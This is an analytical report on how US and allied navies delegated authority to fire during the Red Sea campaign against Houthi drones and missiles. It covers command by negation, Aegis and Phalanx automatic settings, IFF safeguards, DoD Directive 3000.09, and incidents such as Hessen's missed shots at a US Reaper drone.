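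If the weapons USS Carney shot down in its first engagement were heading for Israel, as the Pentagon thought possible, the captain needed either a standing authorisation to help defend Israel or a reasonable belief at the time that his own ship was in danger. When officials describe a shot only as self-defence, as one did after USS Mason shot down a drone in December 2023, they may mean that the ship was defending itself or that it was defending others.

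Paradis's crews also had to consider whether the Houthis were pirates, because this affected their authority to defend other ships. A US warship repressing piracy may defend the vessels it is assisting as if they were part of its own unit, whatever flag they fly, without special authorisation. But the law of the sea confines piracy to acts committed for private ends, and the Houthis said theirs were political.

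### The admiral's release of weapons

Rear Admiral Marc Miguez, who commanded the Eisenhower carrier strike group, wrote that his captains did not have to ask him for "batteries release", which is permission to fire their missiles. They knew what he intended and could act on it. When missiles and drones arrived together, he wrote, the problem was too complex and too fast for one person to manage. His article, "IKE Carrier Strike Group and the Red Sea Crisis", was published in July 2024 in Proceedings, the magazine of the US Naval Institute. He wrote it in early June, while he was still at sea in command of the group; Carrier Strike Group 2 records that he handed over on 16 June.

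This worked because the strike group had already divided its duties. Under the Navy's system of composite warfare, the admiral keeps overall command but puts a different officer in charge of each kind of fighting. In the Eisenhower group, the commodore of the destroyer squadron moved the destroyers between the Red Sea, the Bab el-Mandeb and the Gulf of Aden. The air and missile defence commander ran air defence for the whole sector, together with coalition partners and the air operations centre that coordinates aircraft across the region. The admiral and the fleet planned jointly with these officers, then left them to carry out the plan.

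Captains could already defend their own ships and nearby US forces, so the release must have given them some further authority. Miguez did not say what it was, but one likely possibility is that captains could fire without waiting for an air defence commander to assign targets. If three destroyers can all reach the same missile, the commander would normally assign it to one of them. Without that assignment, each might fire two interceptors, using six on one target while a second missile gets through. Letting captains decide for themselves saves time but loses some of this coordination. The release probably also covered threats to merchant ships, where the captain has no inherent right to fire.

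Miguez also promised that he would always back his commanders' decisions. This may have been as important as the formal permission. A captain with every legal right to shoot might still hesitate if he expected a mistake to end his career, and he had no time to hesitate against a ballistic missile. But Miguez made that promise only to his own group. Truman's group, which included Gettysburg, arrived about six months after he left and had a different commander, so his article is not evidence of what Gettysburg's captain had been told.

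### Command by negation

The doctrine behind this arrangement is command by negation. A subordinate acts without asking, and a superior who is following events steps in only to forbid or change the action. *Mission Command at Sea and Command by Veto*, an article in the Australian Army Journal, explains it using the Australian name.<br>

According to *Mission Command at Sea and Command by Veto*, the delegation has defined limits, and the officer who made it must be present, in the room or on a radio circuit. It normally covers defensive or routine actions that the force has planned beforehand. The subordinate must have the right training and share the superior's understanding of the tactical situation. The article also quotes *Joint Publication 3-32*, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's doctrine for maritime operations, under which the subordinate acts "without delay" but always keeps the officer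 in tactical command informed.

This differs from the freedom of captains in the age of sail, who acted alone because a message home took weeks or months and their superiors usually knew less than they did. A modern admiral can talk to his captains at any moment and may have a better overall picture than any of them. He delegates because they do not have time to ask him and wait for an answer. He also keeps a veto, which a distant admiralty had no practical way to use.

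The admiral can veto a shot only if he hears about it before the ship fires. Suppose a crew has 20 seconds to deal with a ballistic missile and announces its intention to fire after ten. The admiral or his staff then have ten seconds to hear the announcement, find the track, notice that something is wrong and get an order through. If the target were a drone half an hour away, they could discuss the shot with the ship. The veto is therefore most useful against slow targets, for which the captain could often have asked permission anyway. If a crew mistakes a slow jet for a cruise missile, it will act as quickly as it would against a missile, and the admiral will have just as little time to intervene.

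Another weakness is that silence can be mistaken for consent. A captain who announces that he is about to fire and hears no objection may assume that his superior agrees. But the superior may not have heard him, may be busy with another track or may have the same false identity on his own screen, and the captain cannot tell these cases apart. The problem was worse on Gettysburg because the ship's captain was also the group's air and missile defence commander, the officer who would ordinarily have supervised a captain's air defence decisions. A later section examines why nobody stopped Gettysburg.

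### The captain's delegation to the watch

Before warships had radar, a captain could usually command from the bridge and sleep in a small cabin a few metres away. Most major navies introduced radar during the Second World War. It produced more information than a bridge crew could quickly display and combine, so the US Navy created the combat information center. Aircraft and guided weapons then made engagements so fast that a captain could no longer be rested, informed and on hand whenever one began. According to *Mission Command at Sea and Command by Veto*, captains therefore began to let trained warfare officers make decisions for them, usually about weapons.

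The captain decides which actions the officer may take alone, which he must report immediately afterwards and which only the captain may order. In the Australian practice that the article describes, these limits can change with the threat, the readiness of the weapons and whether the captain is in the room. For example, an officer might answer a radio challenge from a foreign warship with an approved reply and tell the captain straight afterwards. Whatever the limits, the officer may use force to defend the ship, and he informs the captain afterwards.

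A US captain could not have made every decision to fire himself. If he spent 12 hours a day in the combat information center and the Houthis launched at random times, half of their weapons would arrive while he was elsewhere. If he needed a minute to wake up and reach the room while a ballistic missile was on its way, he would have little or no time left to decide, and he would not have watched the situation develop. A tactical action officer who had been at the screens for hours might well make the better decision.

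The people at those screens could be junior. In January 2024, Lieutenant (junior grade) James Rodney, who held the Navy's second-lowest officer rank, told a reporter visiting one of the Eisenhower group's ships that the watch had minutes and sometimes only seconds to react (Good Morning America, *What it's like aboard a US warship on the front lines*). He may not have been able to order a launch himself, but the officer who could relied on people like him to identify the tracks.

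It is unclear how often a tactical action officer fired while the captain was out of the room. The captains who spoke publicly about their engagements, such as Smith of USS Mason, described having seconds to decide, which suggests that they tried to be present for the most dangerous attacks. The investigation into the Gettysburg shootdown attributed the decision to the captain himself, so it was not a case of a watch officer exceeding delegated authority. If a watch officer had given the order, the captain would still have been accountable for it, as a captain is for any decision he delegates.

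### Strikes on launchers ashore

A US destroyer carries SM-2s and Tomahawk land-attack cruise missiles in the same kind of launch cell. The captain could fire an SM-2 at an incoming missile on his own authority, but he could not choose a launcher in Yemen and fire a Tomahawk at it. *Mission Command at Sea and Command by Veto* explains that a higher headquarters develops and approves a Tomahawk mission. The ship supplies the missile and is responsible for its safe flight over water. On board, only the captain may carry out the order, and he never delegates it to a warfare officer.

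The difference makes sense because a crew can see an incoming missile on its own radar and has seconds to stop it. The crew generally cannot see who is standing near a launcher 200 km away, and whoever plans the attack usually has time to find out. A strike on another country's territory can also widen a war. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Carrier Held Back in Fight With Houthis to Avoid Angering Iran* (2024) reports that Miguez, after leaving his command, suggested that his group had been instructed to limit large strikes to avoid upsetting the balance of deterrence with Iran.

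Little more than a week after President Biden ordered the first strikes in January 2024, the Eisenhower group was carrying out pre-emptive strikes almost daily, according to Good Morning America. Miguez called such attacks "self-defense strikes". His group used its own aircraft and intelligence, along with Reaper surveillance drones from outside the group, to find weapons before the Houthis could launch them. He argued that the best time to stop a missile was before launch, since a crew has so little time to respond afterwards.

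If hitting a missile on its launcher is self-defence, why did captains, who have an inherent right of self-defence, need anyone's approval to do it? A Houthi crew preparing to fire a missile at a destroyer could well be showing hostile intent, since an "imminent" threat need not be immediate. But the same reasoning could extend to a missile in a warehouse, or to the factory that made it, and at some point the captain would be waging war on his own authority. The *Rules of Engagement* chapter acknowledges that the line between self-defence and carrying out a mission is not always clear, and that people at different levels of command may draw it differently.

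Well before the Red Sea campaign, Colonel Gary Corn, a US Army lawyer, argued in *Should the Best Offense Ever Be a Good Defense?* that the standing rules had encouraged forces to confuse self-defence with offensive targeting, particularly during long counter-insurgency wars. How an attack is classified helps determine who has to approve it. According to the Lieber Institute article, questions about who could engage targets ashore, and when, caused unnecessary delays in the Red Sea. Paradis adds that the delays caused no military casualties, but she doubts that US forces would be as lucky in a future war.

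Under Biden, the White House had to approve large offensive strikes, while commanders in the region could attack weapons that appeared ready to fire. President Trump loosened these limits when Operation Rough Rider began in March 2025. Two days into the operation, Lieutenant General Alexus Grynkewich, the Joint Staff's director of operations, told reporters that the president had delegated authority through the secretary of defence to the operational commander, so that forces could act faster when they found a target. That commander, the four-star general in charge of Central Command, could now order offensive strikes without White House approval for each one. A destroyer captain still needed an order from higher command to fire a Tomahawk into Yemen.

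## Did the weapons fire by themselves?

There is no public evidence that a US warship in the Red Sea fired a missile automatically. Aegis and the short-range Phalanx gun both have settings that let them fire without a person approving each shot. But the Navy has not said how often crews used those settings, and the captains who spoke about their engagements described people deciding to fire. Navy investigators attributed the shot that destroyed the American jet in December 2024 to Gettysburg's captain. Computers, and the specialists ashore who helped adjust them, still influenced such decisions by affecting what crews saw on their screens.

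### From manual to automatic fire

Aegis automates tracking and firing calculations even when a person makes every decision to shoot, so calling it "automated" doesn't tell us who decides to fire. The U.S. Navy says operators select a weapon, and the system calculates when to fire and where the missile should meet its target. According to the Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021), the radar can track more than 100 targets, far more than a watch team could follow by hand.

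The Department of Defense's *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a specification for the Navy's combat system manuals, distinguishes manual, semi-automatic and automatic ways of assigning a weapon to a threat. The table simplifies these and adds Phalanx's two air defence settings.

| Setting | Who or what selects the target | Who consents to the shot | How a person can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis, manual | An operator | The captain or tactical action officer | Withhold the order |
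| Aegis, semi-automatic | The computer recommends a target and a weapon | The captain or tactical action officer | Withhold the order |
| Aegis, automatic | The computer, from tracks that meet set conditions | Nobody at the time; the captain consented by allowing the setting | Cancel the engagement or block launches |
| Phalanx, manual | The gun's own radar and computer | An operator, who presses the fire button | Leave the button alone |
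| Phalanx, automatic | The gun's own radar and computer | Nobody at the time | Order the gun to hold fire |

The semi-automatic setting requires a person to act before the system fires, whereas the automatic setting, which Aegis crews call "Auto-Special", lets it fire unless a person intervenes. This applies command by negation to a computer, and an operator may have only a few seconds to stop a launch. Crews can also combine settings, for example by letting the system fire automatically at sea-skimming missiles while making all other firing decisions themselves.

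US carriers use a different combat system, the Ship Self-Defense System, which has a similar choice of settings. According to *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, a page from a Navy training manual, the Ship Self-Defense System recommends an engagement to its operators or, in automatic mode, fires the weapons itself. It can also jam the attacker's radar or launch decoys.

Phalanx has its own radars and can work without Aegis. Its computer looks for approaching objects whose speed and course threaten the ship. It does not use IFF to check whether they are friendly, so the crew has to stop it from firing at their own side. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the frigate USS Jarrett had its Phalanx in an automatic mode when the battleship USS Missouri released a cloud of metal strips to confuse an Iraqi missile. The gun fired at the cloud, and several rounds hit Missouri.

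### Doctrine statements

Aegis crews control the system's automatic reactions through doctrine statements. Each statement lists conditions that the computer checks against every track and the action it should take when a track meets all of them, such as alerting the crew or, if they have allowed it, launching a missile. The Department of Defense's specification describes crews entering doctrine by hand to adjust and select these reactions. It also requires the manuals to help crews develop the ship's own doctrine, so the people on board can write at least some of the conditions.

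The real values are secret. An invented statement for cruise missiles might read:

- **Speed:** more than 250 metres per second
- **Height:** below 60 metres
- **Heading:** on course to pass within 2 km of the ship
- **Range:** less than 25 km
- **Identity:** neither friendly nor civilian
- **Action:** alert the crew or, if they have enabled automatic fire, launch two SM-2s

A cruise missile flying at 280 metres per second, 10 metres above the surface, would meet every condition when it came within 25 km, 89 seconds before impact. A carrier jet slowing to land, at about 70 metres per second, would fail the speed test even if the crew had wrongly identified it as hostile. An F/A-18 at 340 knots and 10,000 feet would fail both the speed and height tests. Conditions set for this kind of cruise missile therefore give some protection to misidentified aircraft.

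These conditions protect friendly aircraft much less when the threat is a drone. To include drones, the crew would have to change the speed range to, say, 40 to 80 metres per second and raise the height limit to 1,000 metres. A Navy helicopter or a jet returning to the carrier could meet both conditions, and would sometimes also be heading towards the ship. Identity would then be the only condition protecting it. The radar measures speed, height, heading and range directly, but identity depends on a radio reply, a data link or somebody's judgement, any of which can be wrong.

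False echoes are another reason for caution. The "leaders" that crews saw in the Red Sea seemed to approach fast enough to meet the speed condition in the invented missile statement. If the radar also gave one a low height, a ship on an automatic setting could waste two missiles on a false echo from hot air and sand. If the system alerted the crew instead of firing, they would at least have a chance to recognise the echo.

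A captain who enables automatic fire gives permission in advance, much as an admiral does when authorising a captain to shoot. But a captain with that permission can still notice something odd about a track and hold fire, whereas the computer checks only the conditions that someone thought to include.

### What is known about the Red Sea

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists Phalanx and Aegis among the systems that can, under defined conditions, select and engage targets without a person triggering each shot. The listing doesn't show which settings crews used against the Houthis.

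The engagement most likely to have been automatic was on 30 January 2024, when USS Gravely's Phalanx destroyed a cruise missile about a mile away. The official announcement that Ziezulewicz reported did not name the weapon or its setting. Officials later told CNN about the gun, but do not appear to have said whether it fired in automatic mode.

The short time available also does not show whether Phalanx fired automatically. If it began tracking the missile at 5 km (an assumed figure) and the missile flew at 1,100 km/h, the missile took about ten seconds to come within a mile of the ship. That was long enough for an operator already waiting at the console to press the button. Automatic fire would have been sensible if the crew knew that no friendly aircraft were near, but nobody has confirmed that they used it.

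There is more evidence of human decisions in missile engagements. The captains of USS Carney and USS Mason said they had seconds to decide what to do about ballistic missiles, and an officer would have little reason to describe making a decision that the computer had made for him. Their accounts fit the manual and semi-automatic settings equally well. They cover only some of the engagements, so they can't rule out automatic fire in the others.

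Officers have discussed Aegis settings mainly in connection with the radar. Commander Robertson of Carney said his crew adjusted the system to suit the environment. A US Naval Institute News report, republished in Australian Naval Institute (2024), describes Mason's crew replaying their engagements for sailors from another destroyer, USS John S. McCain, and showing them how they had set up the system. The details of that setup are not public. It would be useful to know which doctrine statements were active, which could launch a missile, and whether crews changed them when friendly aircraft were returning to the carrier.

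### The friend-or-foe check before launch

Kevin Eyer, a retired Navy captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, describes a last safeguard in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. Before any missile launch, the ship automatically sends the target a Mode 5 IFF query. If the target returns a valid friendly reply, the missile system blocks the launch. By his account, the check applies no matter who decided to shoot, so it could stop even a captain who was certain he was facing an enemy missile.

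For the safeguard to work, several things have to happen in order:

1. The aircraft receives the question.
2. Its transponder, the radio that answers automatically, sends a valid reply.
3. The ship receives and decodes the reply.
4. The ship's equipment matches the reply to the correct track.
5. The reply reaches the computer that controls whether the missile can launch.

If any step fails, the computer has no friendly answer and doesn't block the launch, even if the aircraft replied correctly. Eyer writes that on Gettysburg some Mode 5 messages got stuck in the command and decision computer, the part of Aegis that connects with the IFF equipment. He wrote before the Navy finished its investigation and did not name his sources, so his account of that night needs checking against the official findings. His description of how the safeguard normally works draws on his own experience of command.

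The Navy could not simply reverse the rule and block every launch until the target was confirmed hostile. Houthi missiles never reply to IFF interrogation, so holding fire on silent targets would also block shots at those missiles. The system therefore has to permit shots at silent targets, and a friendly jet loses its protection if its reply is not received.

Asking again helps only with some failures. Suppose that 2 per cent of answers from friendly aircraft fail to reach the computer. If the failures are independent, the probability of losing three answers in a row is 0.02³, or one in 125,000. But if a software fault holds up every answer from a particular aircraft, repeating the question does not help, and the chance of failure stays at 2 per cent.

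The orders in force can make a missing reply more dangerous. Eyer writes that when a strike group is under air attack, its escorts have to destroy anything "not positively identified as friendly". Gettysburg's orders remain secret, but if they were worded like that, one missing reply could both remove the technical block and give the crew a reason to fire.

### Changes made from shore

Aegis settings changed during a deployment. In Fabey's *US destroyer commanding officer touts reach-back support for Aegis operations*, Robertson describes sending data ashore in real time. Tactics instructors at the Naval Surface and Mine Warfighting Development Center and analysts from the Corona Division of Naval Sea Systems Command, the Navy's engineering organisation, studied how the system was performing, and their feedback helped Carney's sailors adjust it. Robertson said that Aegis performed differently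 in the mornings and evenings. An article on CIMSEC, a maritime security website, quotes a passage explaining that the environment can affect both the radar's configuration and the choice of missile doctrine.

Mason sent about five terabytes of data to the same centre during its deployment, according to the Australian Naval Institute. Captain Joseph Baggett, who ran the Navy's surface warfare schools, said that extracting a ship's data and returning feedback to the fleet might once have taken 55 days but could now take 72 hours. Vice Admiral McLane later gave somewhat shorter times, perhaps for a different part of the process. By either account, a crew could learn from an attack during the same deployment.

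Faster feedback let crews make repairs, updates and adjustments during combat operations. Public accounts don't clearly distinguish new settings from new software. Crews can change many settings on board, but engineers ashore have to write and test new code, so evidence that settings changed within days isn't evidence that the software did.

Changing a radar setting can affect which objects the crew notices. For example, a specialist thousands of kilometres away might advise a ship to discard echoes approaching at less than 60 metres per second, because most of them are clutter. The screen would become easier to read, but a drone flying at 56 metres per second would disappear from it. Lowering the limit to 40 would bring back the drone along with some of the clutter. Real radars use more than speed to sort echoes, but the crew on watch would still face the consequences of a setting that the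 specialist had helped to choose.

The crew may know still less about the software. Station HYPO's article says that Naval Sea Systems Command decides which faults it must fix before delivering a program, and that crews don't learn about the rest. Eyer accepts that this is usually reasonable, because the remaining faults are normally trivial and a perfect program would cost too much and arrive too late. But engineers may judge a fault minor when it could disable a safeguard in combat, and a captain who doesn't know about the fault has no reason to make an extra check.

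The data also changed Navy training. Baggett said students in a simulator now saw Red Sea clutter and the movements of Houthi drones and missiles. Mason's captain sent his combat systems officer to the carrier USS Theodore Roosevelt to help train its crew before they reached the region. Later crews therefore arrived with some idea of what a real attack looked like on screen, which Carney's crew had lacked in October 2023.

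### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense sets out its policy on weapons that can fire by themselves in *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Such a weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before it enters service. Two of them are the same both times, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The third is the under secretary for research at the first approval and the under secretary for acquisition at the second.

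Human-supervised systems that defend crewed ships don't need this senior review if their intended use meets all of these terms:

- An operator supervises the system.
- It selects and engages "materiel targets", meaning equipment.
- It is for local defence.
- It intercepts attacks that leave very little time or that could overwhelm the defence by their numbers.
- It protects a platform with people on board, either from that platform or through a network.

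These terms closely describe a destroyer using Phalanx or the automatic setting of Aegis against Houthi missiles. A separate exemption for semi-autonomous weapons covers only systems with no autonomous mode. Aegis has such a mode, so it would not qualify even if its crew approved every shot.

Defensive systems are exempted because there is so little time to respond, which is also why navies let captains fire without asking permission. The *Ethical Autonomy Working Paper* (2015) counted at least 30 countries with human-supervised automatic defences against attacks too fast for a person to respond to.

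The directive still requires exempt weapons to be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it requires legal reviews, operator training and realistic testing. The armed services must also test changes made after a system's first operational tests, which matters for a system adjusted during a campaign. The public text doesn't show how much testing any particular change to Aegis received. Regional commanders, such as the head of Central Command, need specific approval to use an exempt system outside the exemption's terms.

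The senior review may have had little practical effect. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) says that officials can waive it when the military need is urgent, and that a Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons the updated process covered.

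A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The Department of War, as the Pentagon is now named, still showed the January 2023 edition in its official list, *DoW Directives*, in mid-August. It does not appear to have published a replacement by early October. In June, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked how the new version would prevent autonomous systems from firing on American service members (Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, 2026).

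## How did allied navies give their captains authority to fire?

Allied captains in the Red Sea could fire on their own authority at a drone or missile attacking their ship, and several also fired to protect merchant ships. Their governments decided whether the ship took part, where it could fight and whether to bomb Yemen. The US-led Operation Prosperity Guardian left each warship under its own country's rules, while the EU's Operation Aspides gave its ships a shared mandate that allowed only defence. In February 2024 the German frigate Hessen, newly arrived for Aspides, checked with allies about an unidentified drone and then fired two missiles at it. Both missed, and the drone was later identified as an American Reaper.

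### Two operations

A frigate that joined Prosperity Guardian coordinated its patrols with Task Force 153 in Bahrain, but its own government gave it permission to fire. Each government could set its own conditions, which remain largely secret.

Aspides ships shared a legal basis in *Council Decision (CFSP) 2024/583* (2024), through which the Council of the EU created the operation on 8 February 2024. The decision allows ships to accompany merchant vessels anywhere from the Red Sea to the Persian Gulf, but to protect them against attack only in a smaller zone. Ships may act in self-defence against "an imminent or ongoing attack on their own, or third-party, vessels". An Aspides captain therefore has a standing basis for defending a foreign merchant ship, while an American captain has one only if Washington grants it.

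The Council approves an operation plan that contains the detailed rules of engagement. The Political and Security Committee, made up of ambassadors from the member states, can amend the rules. The operation commander reports to the committee every two months, so it can supervise the mission but hardly individual shots. The first operation commander, the Greek officer Vasileios Gryparis, worked from a headquarters in Larissa, while an Italian admiral commanded at sea.

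The EU has described "defensive" in a way that sounds stricter than the Council's text. When Hessen destroyed a Houthi sea drone in March 2024, the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) said in *German ship FGS Hessen destroys Unmanned Sea Vehicle* (2024) that any response would come "as a consequence of an attack". But it justified that shot by a "direct and imminent threat", so it evidently counted an approaching weapon as an attack, and captains did not have to wait to be hit before firing.

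The Aspides mandate ruled out bombing launchers ashore. *Decision-Making and Cultural Factors in Combat* (Simoneau-Byrne, Saliou and colleagues, 2025) points out that the American and British strikes on Yemen belonged to a separate operation, Poseidon Archer, rather than to Prosperity Guardian. A Danish frigate in Prosperity Guardian therefore had much the same job as an Italian one in Aspides.

| Ship | Date | Whose orders it was under | What it was defending |
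|---|---|---|---|
| Languedoc (France) | 9 December 2023 | Paris | Itself |
| Languedoc (France) | 11 December 2023 | Paris | A Norwegian tanker |
| Diamond (Britain) | Night of 15–16 December 2023 | London | Merchant ships |
| Hessen (Germany) | 26 February 2024 | Aspides | Probably merchant ships |
| Caio Duilio (Italy) | 2 March 2024 | Rome | Itself |
| Iver Huitfeldt (Denmark) | 9 March 2024 | Copenhagen, within Prosperity Guardian | Itself and ships nearby |

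### Languedoc and Diamond

The first French and British shootdowns happened before either operation existed, so the captains must have been acting on national authority.

On the evening of 9 December, the French frigate Languedoc shot down two drones, two hours apart, flying straight at it from the Yemeni coast about 110 km away. Two days later it destroyed another drone, which was threatening the Norwegian tanker Strinda after a missile had set the tanker on fire. Shooting down the first two drones was plain self-defence, but shooting down the third required some authority to protect a foreign ship. It isn't clear whether the captain had that authority from the start or received it from Paris after the first attack.

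The British destroyer HMS Diamond shot down a suspected attack drone with a single Sea Viper missile on the night of 15 to 16 December, the Royal Navy's first shootdown of an aerial target since the 1991 Gulf War. Grant Shapps, the defence secretary, said the drone had been targeting merchant shipping, which suggests that Diamond's captain already had permission to defend civilian vessels. The government kept control of the decision to attack Yemen. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, authorised the first British air strikes in January 2024 after consulting his cabinet. France did not take part in the strikes.

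### Caio Duilio

The Italian destroyer Caio Duilio shot down a drone with its 76 mm gun on 2 March 2024, three days before Italy's parliament approved the country's part in Aspides. The Italian defence ministry said that the ship had acted in self-defence and that the drone had been about 6 km away, flying towards it. At 200 km/h, a drone covers that distance in just under two minutes.

According to *"Hesse" on fire* (2024), an article in the German naval magazine marineforum, France, Spain and Italy were running their ships in the area directly from their capitals at the time. Rome still may not have approved the shot, since the captain had less than two minutes left. He might have called Rome earlier, when the drone was further away, but the ministry has not said when the crew first detected it. In any case, self-defence gave him a reason to fire that did not depend on the vote.

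### Hessen

Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, has to approve armed missions abroad. It approved this one on 23 February 2024 with 538 of 573 votes, according to Stenzel and Posey's *Analyzing the German Frigate Hessen's Near-Miss of a U.S. Drone*. The frigate Hessen was already waiting nearby and entered the southern Red Sea the next day, Janes reports.

The German government's motion to the Bundestag, *Beteiligung bewaffneter deutscher Streitkräfte an der durch die Europäische Union geführten Operation* (2024), set limits that no captain could change. It allowed up to 700 personnel until 28 February 2025, and it excluded the Persian Gulf, the Strait of Hormuz and the northern Gulf of Oman from the task of protecting ships against attack. German forces could use force to protect themselves, other Aspides forces and, under the legal heading of *Nothilfe* (defence of others), third parties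 under attack. The motion did not require a captain to call Berlin before firing, although the unpublished rules of engagement may have.

Sources give different dates for when Hessen fired at the Reaper. The defence ministry said 26 February, according to the German broadcaster DW. A briefing to parliament quoted by marineforum gives 24 February, and Air & Space Forces Magazine, which spoke to US officials, gives 27 February. The ministry's date is the most likely, since it appeared within two days of the event and several other accounts give the same date.

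The frigate's radar detected a drone approaching its area while at least 15 merchant ships were nearby. The drone's transponder was off, so it gave no friendly IFF reply (The War Zone, *German Frigate Mistakenly Fires On MQ-9, Downs Two Houthi Drones*). The crew tried to identify the drone by calling it, but failed. Ministry spokesman Michael Stempfle later said it had been unclear whether the drone could be dangerous (B2, *German dumpling in the Red Sea. An American drone targeted*, 2024).

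Stenzel and Posey describe the drone as flying past the frigate, not towards it, as does marineforum. The reason to shoot was therefore probably the danger to the merchant ships, or the chance that the drone was finding targets for a missile. Neither required a decision within seconds. A Reaper cruises at about 80 metres per second and takes some 20 minutes to fly 100 km, so the crew probably had time to ask someone, which they did.

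Accounts of the answer differ:

- Naval News' *Missile Woes For German Navy Amid Red Sea Operation* reports that liaison staff with Prosperity Guardian said the drone was not theirs and approved an engagement.
- Stenzel and Posey write that Hessen contacted Task Force 153 in Bahrain instead of the Aspides flagship, and that the reply led to the conclusion that the drone was hostile.
- marineforum reports that queries to both operations produced no result.
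- Stempfle said that communication with allied operators "didn't work", according to The Maritime Executive's *German Navy Tried to Shoot Down an American Drone*.
- In the parliamentary briefing, the government said only that Hessen had informed allied ships and aircraft about the drone.

If Bahrain replied that the drone was not American, Hessen's crew acted on false information. If nobody replied, the crew took silence as a reason to go ahead. If the crew merely informed their allies, they left it to the allies to object, much as a subordinate leaves it to a superior under command by negation. In each case, Hessen's commander had the authority to decide. The American staff could tell him what they knew but had no command over a German ship in an EU operation.

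It is also unclear which operation the Reaper was flying for. A US official told Air & Space Forces Magazine that it was working for Prosperity Guardian, which would mean that the operation Hessen consulted failed to recognise its own drone. The German magazine Der Spiegel, as cited by The War Zone, assigned it to a separate counter-terrorism operation. In that case, the liaison staff may have answered truthfully that the drone wasn't theirs, and the Germans may have understood "not ours" as "not friendly". This would have been an easy mistake, because a crew needs to know whether a drone belongs to anyone on its side.

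Secrecy may have made that question impossible to answer. Stenzel and Posey suggest that Task Force 153 either had an incomplete picture or could not share what it knew about a classified flight. marineforum adds that US ships sometimes withhold their Link 16 picture from allies outside the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The Council's founding decision authorised the exchange of secret information with Prosperity Guardian when operations required it. But the two sides had to agree how to exchange it, and the EU could not oblige the Americans to disclose a flight.

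Hessen's own equipment offered little help. Its main radars and combat system date from the late 1990s. More modern systems can compare a target's electromagnetic emissions with a database, and Stenzel and Posey think one might have recognised the Reaper even with its transponder off.

### Why the missiles missed

Hessen fired two SM-2s, and both fell into the sea. Early reports blamed the missiles. On 2 March Naval News added a defence ministry statement that the fault was in how the frigate had guided them. The parliamentary briefing attributed the failure to a technical error in one of the ship's radar systems, and officials have published little else about it.

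Stenzel and Posey infer that the problem involved APAR, the radar that guides Hessen's missiles. They think it was designed to deal with fast bombers and missiles, and may have handled a slow drone on a parallel course badly. marineforum offers a similar explanation, which it calls the cross-range problem. A radar measures distance well but direction less precisely, so the sideways error in a target's position grows with its distance. For example, an error of 0.1 degrees puts the target 17 metres out of place at 10 km and 87 metres at 50 km. This matters less for a missile coming straight at the ship, because the error shrinks as the missile gets closer.

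On 27 February the crew shot down two real Houthi drones about 15 minutes apart, one with the 76 mm gun and the other with a short-range missile. marineforum believes that an Evolved Sea Sparrow, which APAR also guides, had probably missed the first drone. Stenzel and Posey also find hints of this in the official statements. If they are right, the fault persisted after the Reaper incident, which is hard to reconcile with the German military's assurance, reported by DW, that the crew could fix it immediately. The German navy had seldom fired such missiles because they were expensive and scarce. It had test-fired them under near-laboratory conditions, which may be why nobody had found the problem.

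### What Berlin said

Boris Pistorius, the defence minister, confirmed the shots on 28 February without saying whose drone it was. He said the crew had tried and failed to make contact, then fired in accordance with the rules of engagement. Stempfle said it had become clear only in hindsight that the drone was not hostile. The head of the German navy called the crew's conduct a "textbook solution" and said he would have acted in the same way.

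This is defensible as a judgement of procedure. The crew checked for an IFF reply, tried to call the drone and contacted allies before the commander decided. But with a working radar, the same procedure would probably have destroyed an American aircraft. Naval News reports that the frigate broke off the engagement once the drone's identity became clear, though not how the crew learned it. Somebody could identify the Reaper, but the ship received that information only after it had fired.

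A US defence official told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the Reaper was undamaged and carried on with its mission. The official added that Central Command was investigating with the EU and working to keep aircraft and ships' missiles apart. Neither appears to have published the result of the investigation.

### Iver Huitfeldt

The Danish frigate Iver Huitfeldt shot down four drones during a large Houthi attack on 9 March 2024, but for about half an hour a fault involving the radar and combat system prevented the crew from launching missiles. Many of the shells from its 76 mm guns also exploded soon after leaving the barrel. The captain, Commander Sune Lund, reported the failures to his superiors and wrote that people in the navy had known about the problem for years.

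Troels Lund Poulsen, the defence minister, found out only weeks later, after the Danish defence news site Olfi obtained the captain's account. On 3 April he dismissed the chief of defence, General Flemming Lentfer, for failing to inform him.

The captain's authority to fire was not in question, but the Danish government had given it to him, and left his ship in a dangerous place, without knowing that the ship might not be able to defend itself. A government that lets captains fire without asking needs their reports afterwards to judge whether the arrangement still makes sense. In this case there was a report, but senior officers did not pass it on to the minister.

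There is no public evidence that the failures aboard Hessen and Iver Huitfeldt had the same cause, although both ships use APAR and the failures came 12 days apart. The German missiles launched but missed, while the Danish crew could not launch theirs.

### What officers told researchers

Simoneau-Byrne and colleagues at the French Naval Academy are apparently the only researchers to have asked officers from several navies about these decisions. They published their study in Proelium, the journal of Portugal's military academy. They used anonymous interviews and questionnaires to ask about leadership during engagements, the speed and strain of decisions, and how national doctrine affected the threshold for opening fire.

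British and American crews rated their freedom to engage more highly than other crews did, and credited this to flatter command structures and authority delegated in advance. Italian and Spanish crews described more centralised decisions and relied heavily on direct confirmation from national authorities. Officers of all nationalities said time was very short. According to the paper, they often had less than five to eight seconds to decide on defensive fire, though the captains of USS Mason and USS Carney gave somewhat longer times for ballistic missiles.

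The officers also said the decision was made harder by drones with unclear IFF signals, the lack of a standard escalation procedure across EU forces, and worry about the political consequences of hitting the wrong target. Those who had served in NATO's rapid reaction forces reported less stress than those whose experience came mainly from EU missions or national patrols. The officers said experience and simulated drills helped them react accurately more than purely technical training did.

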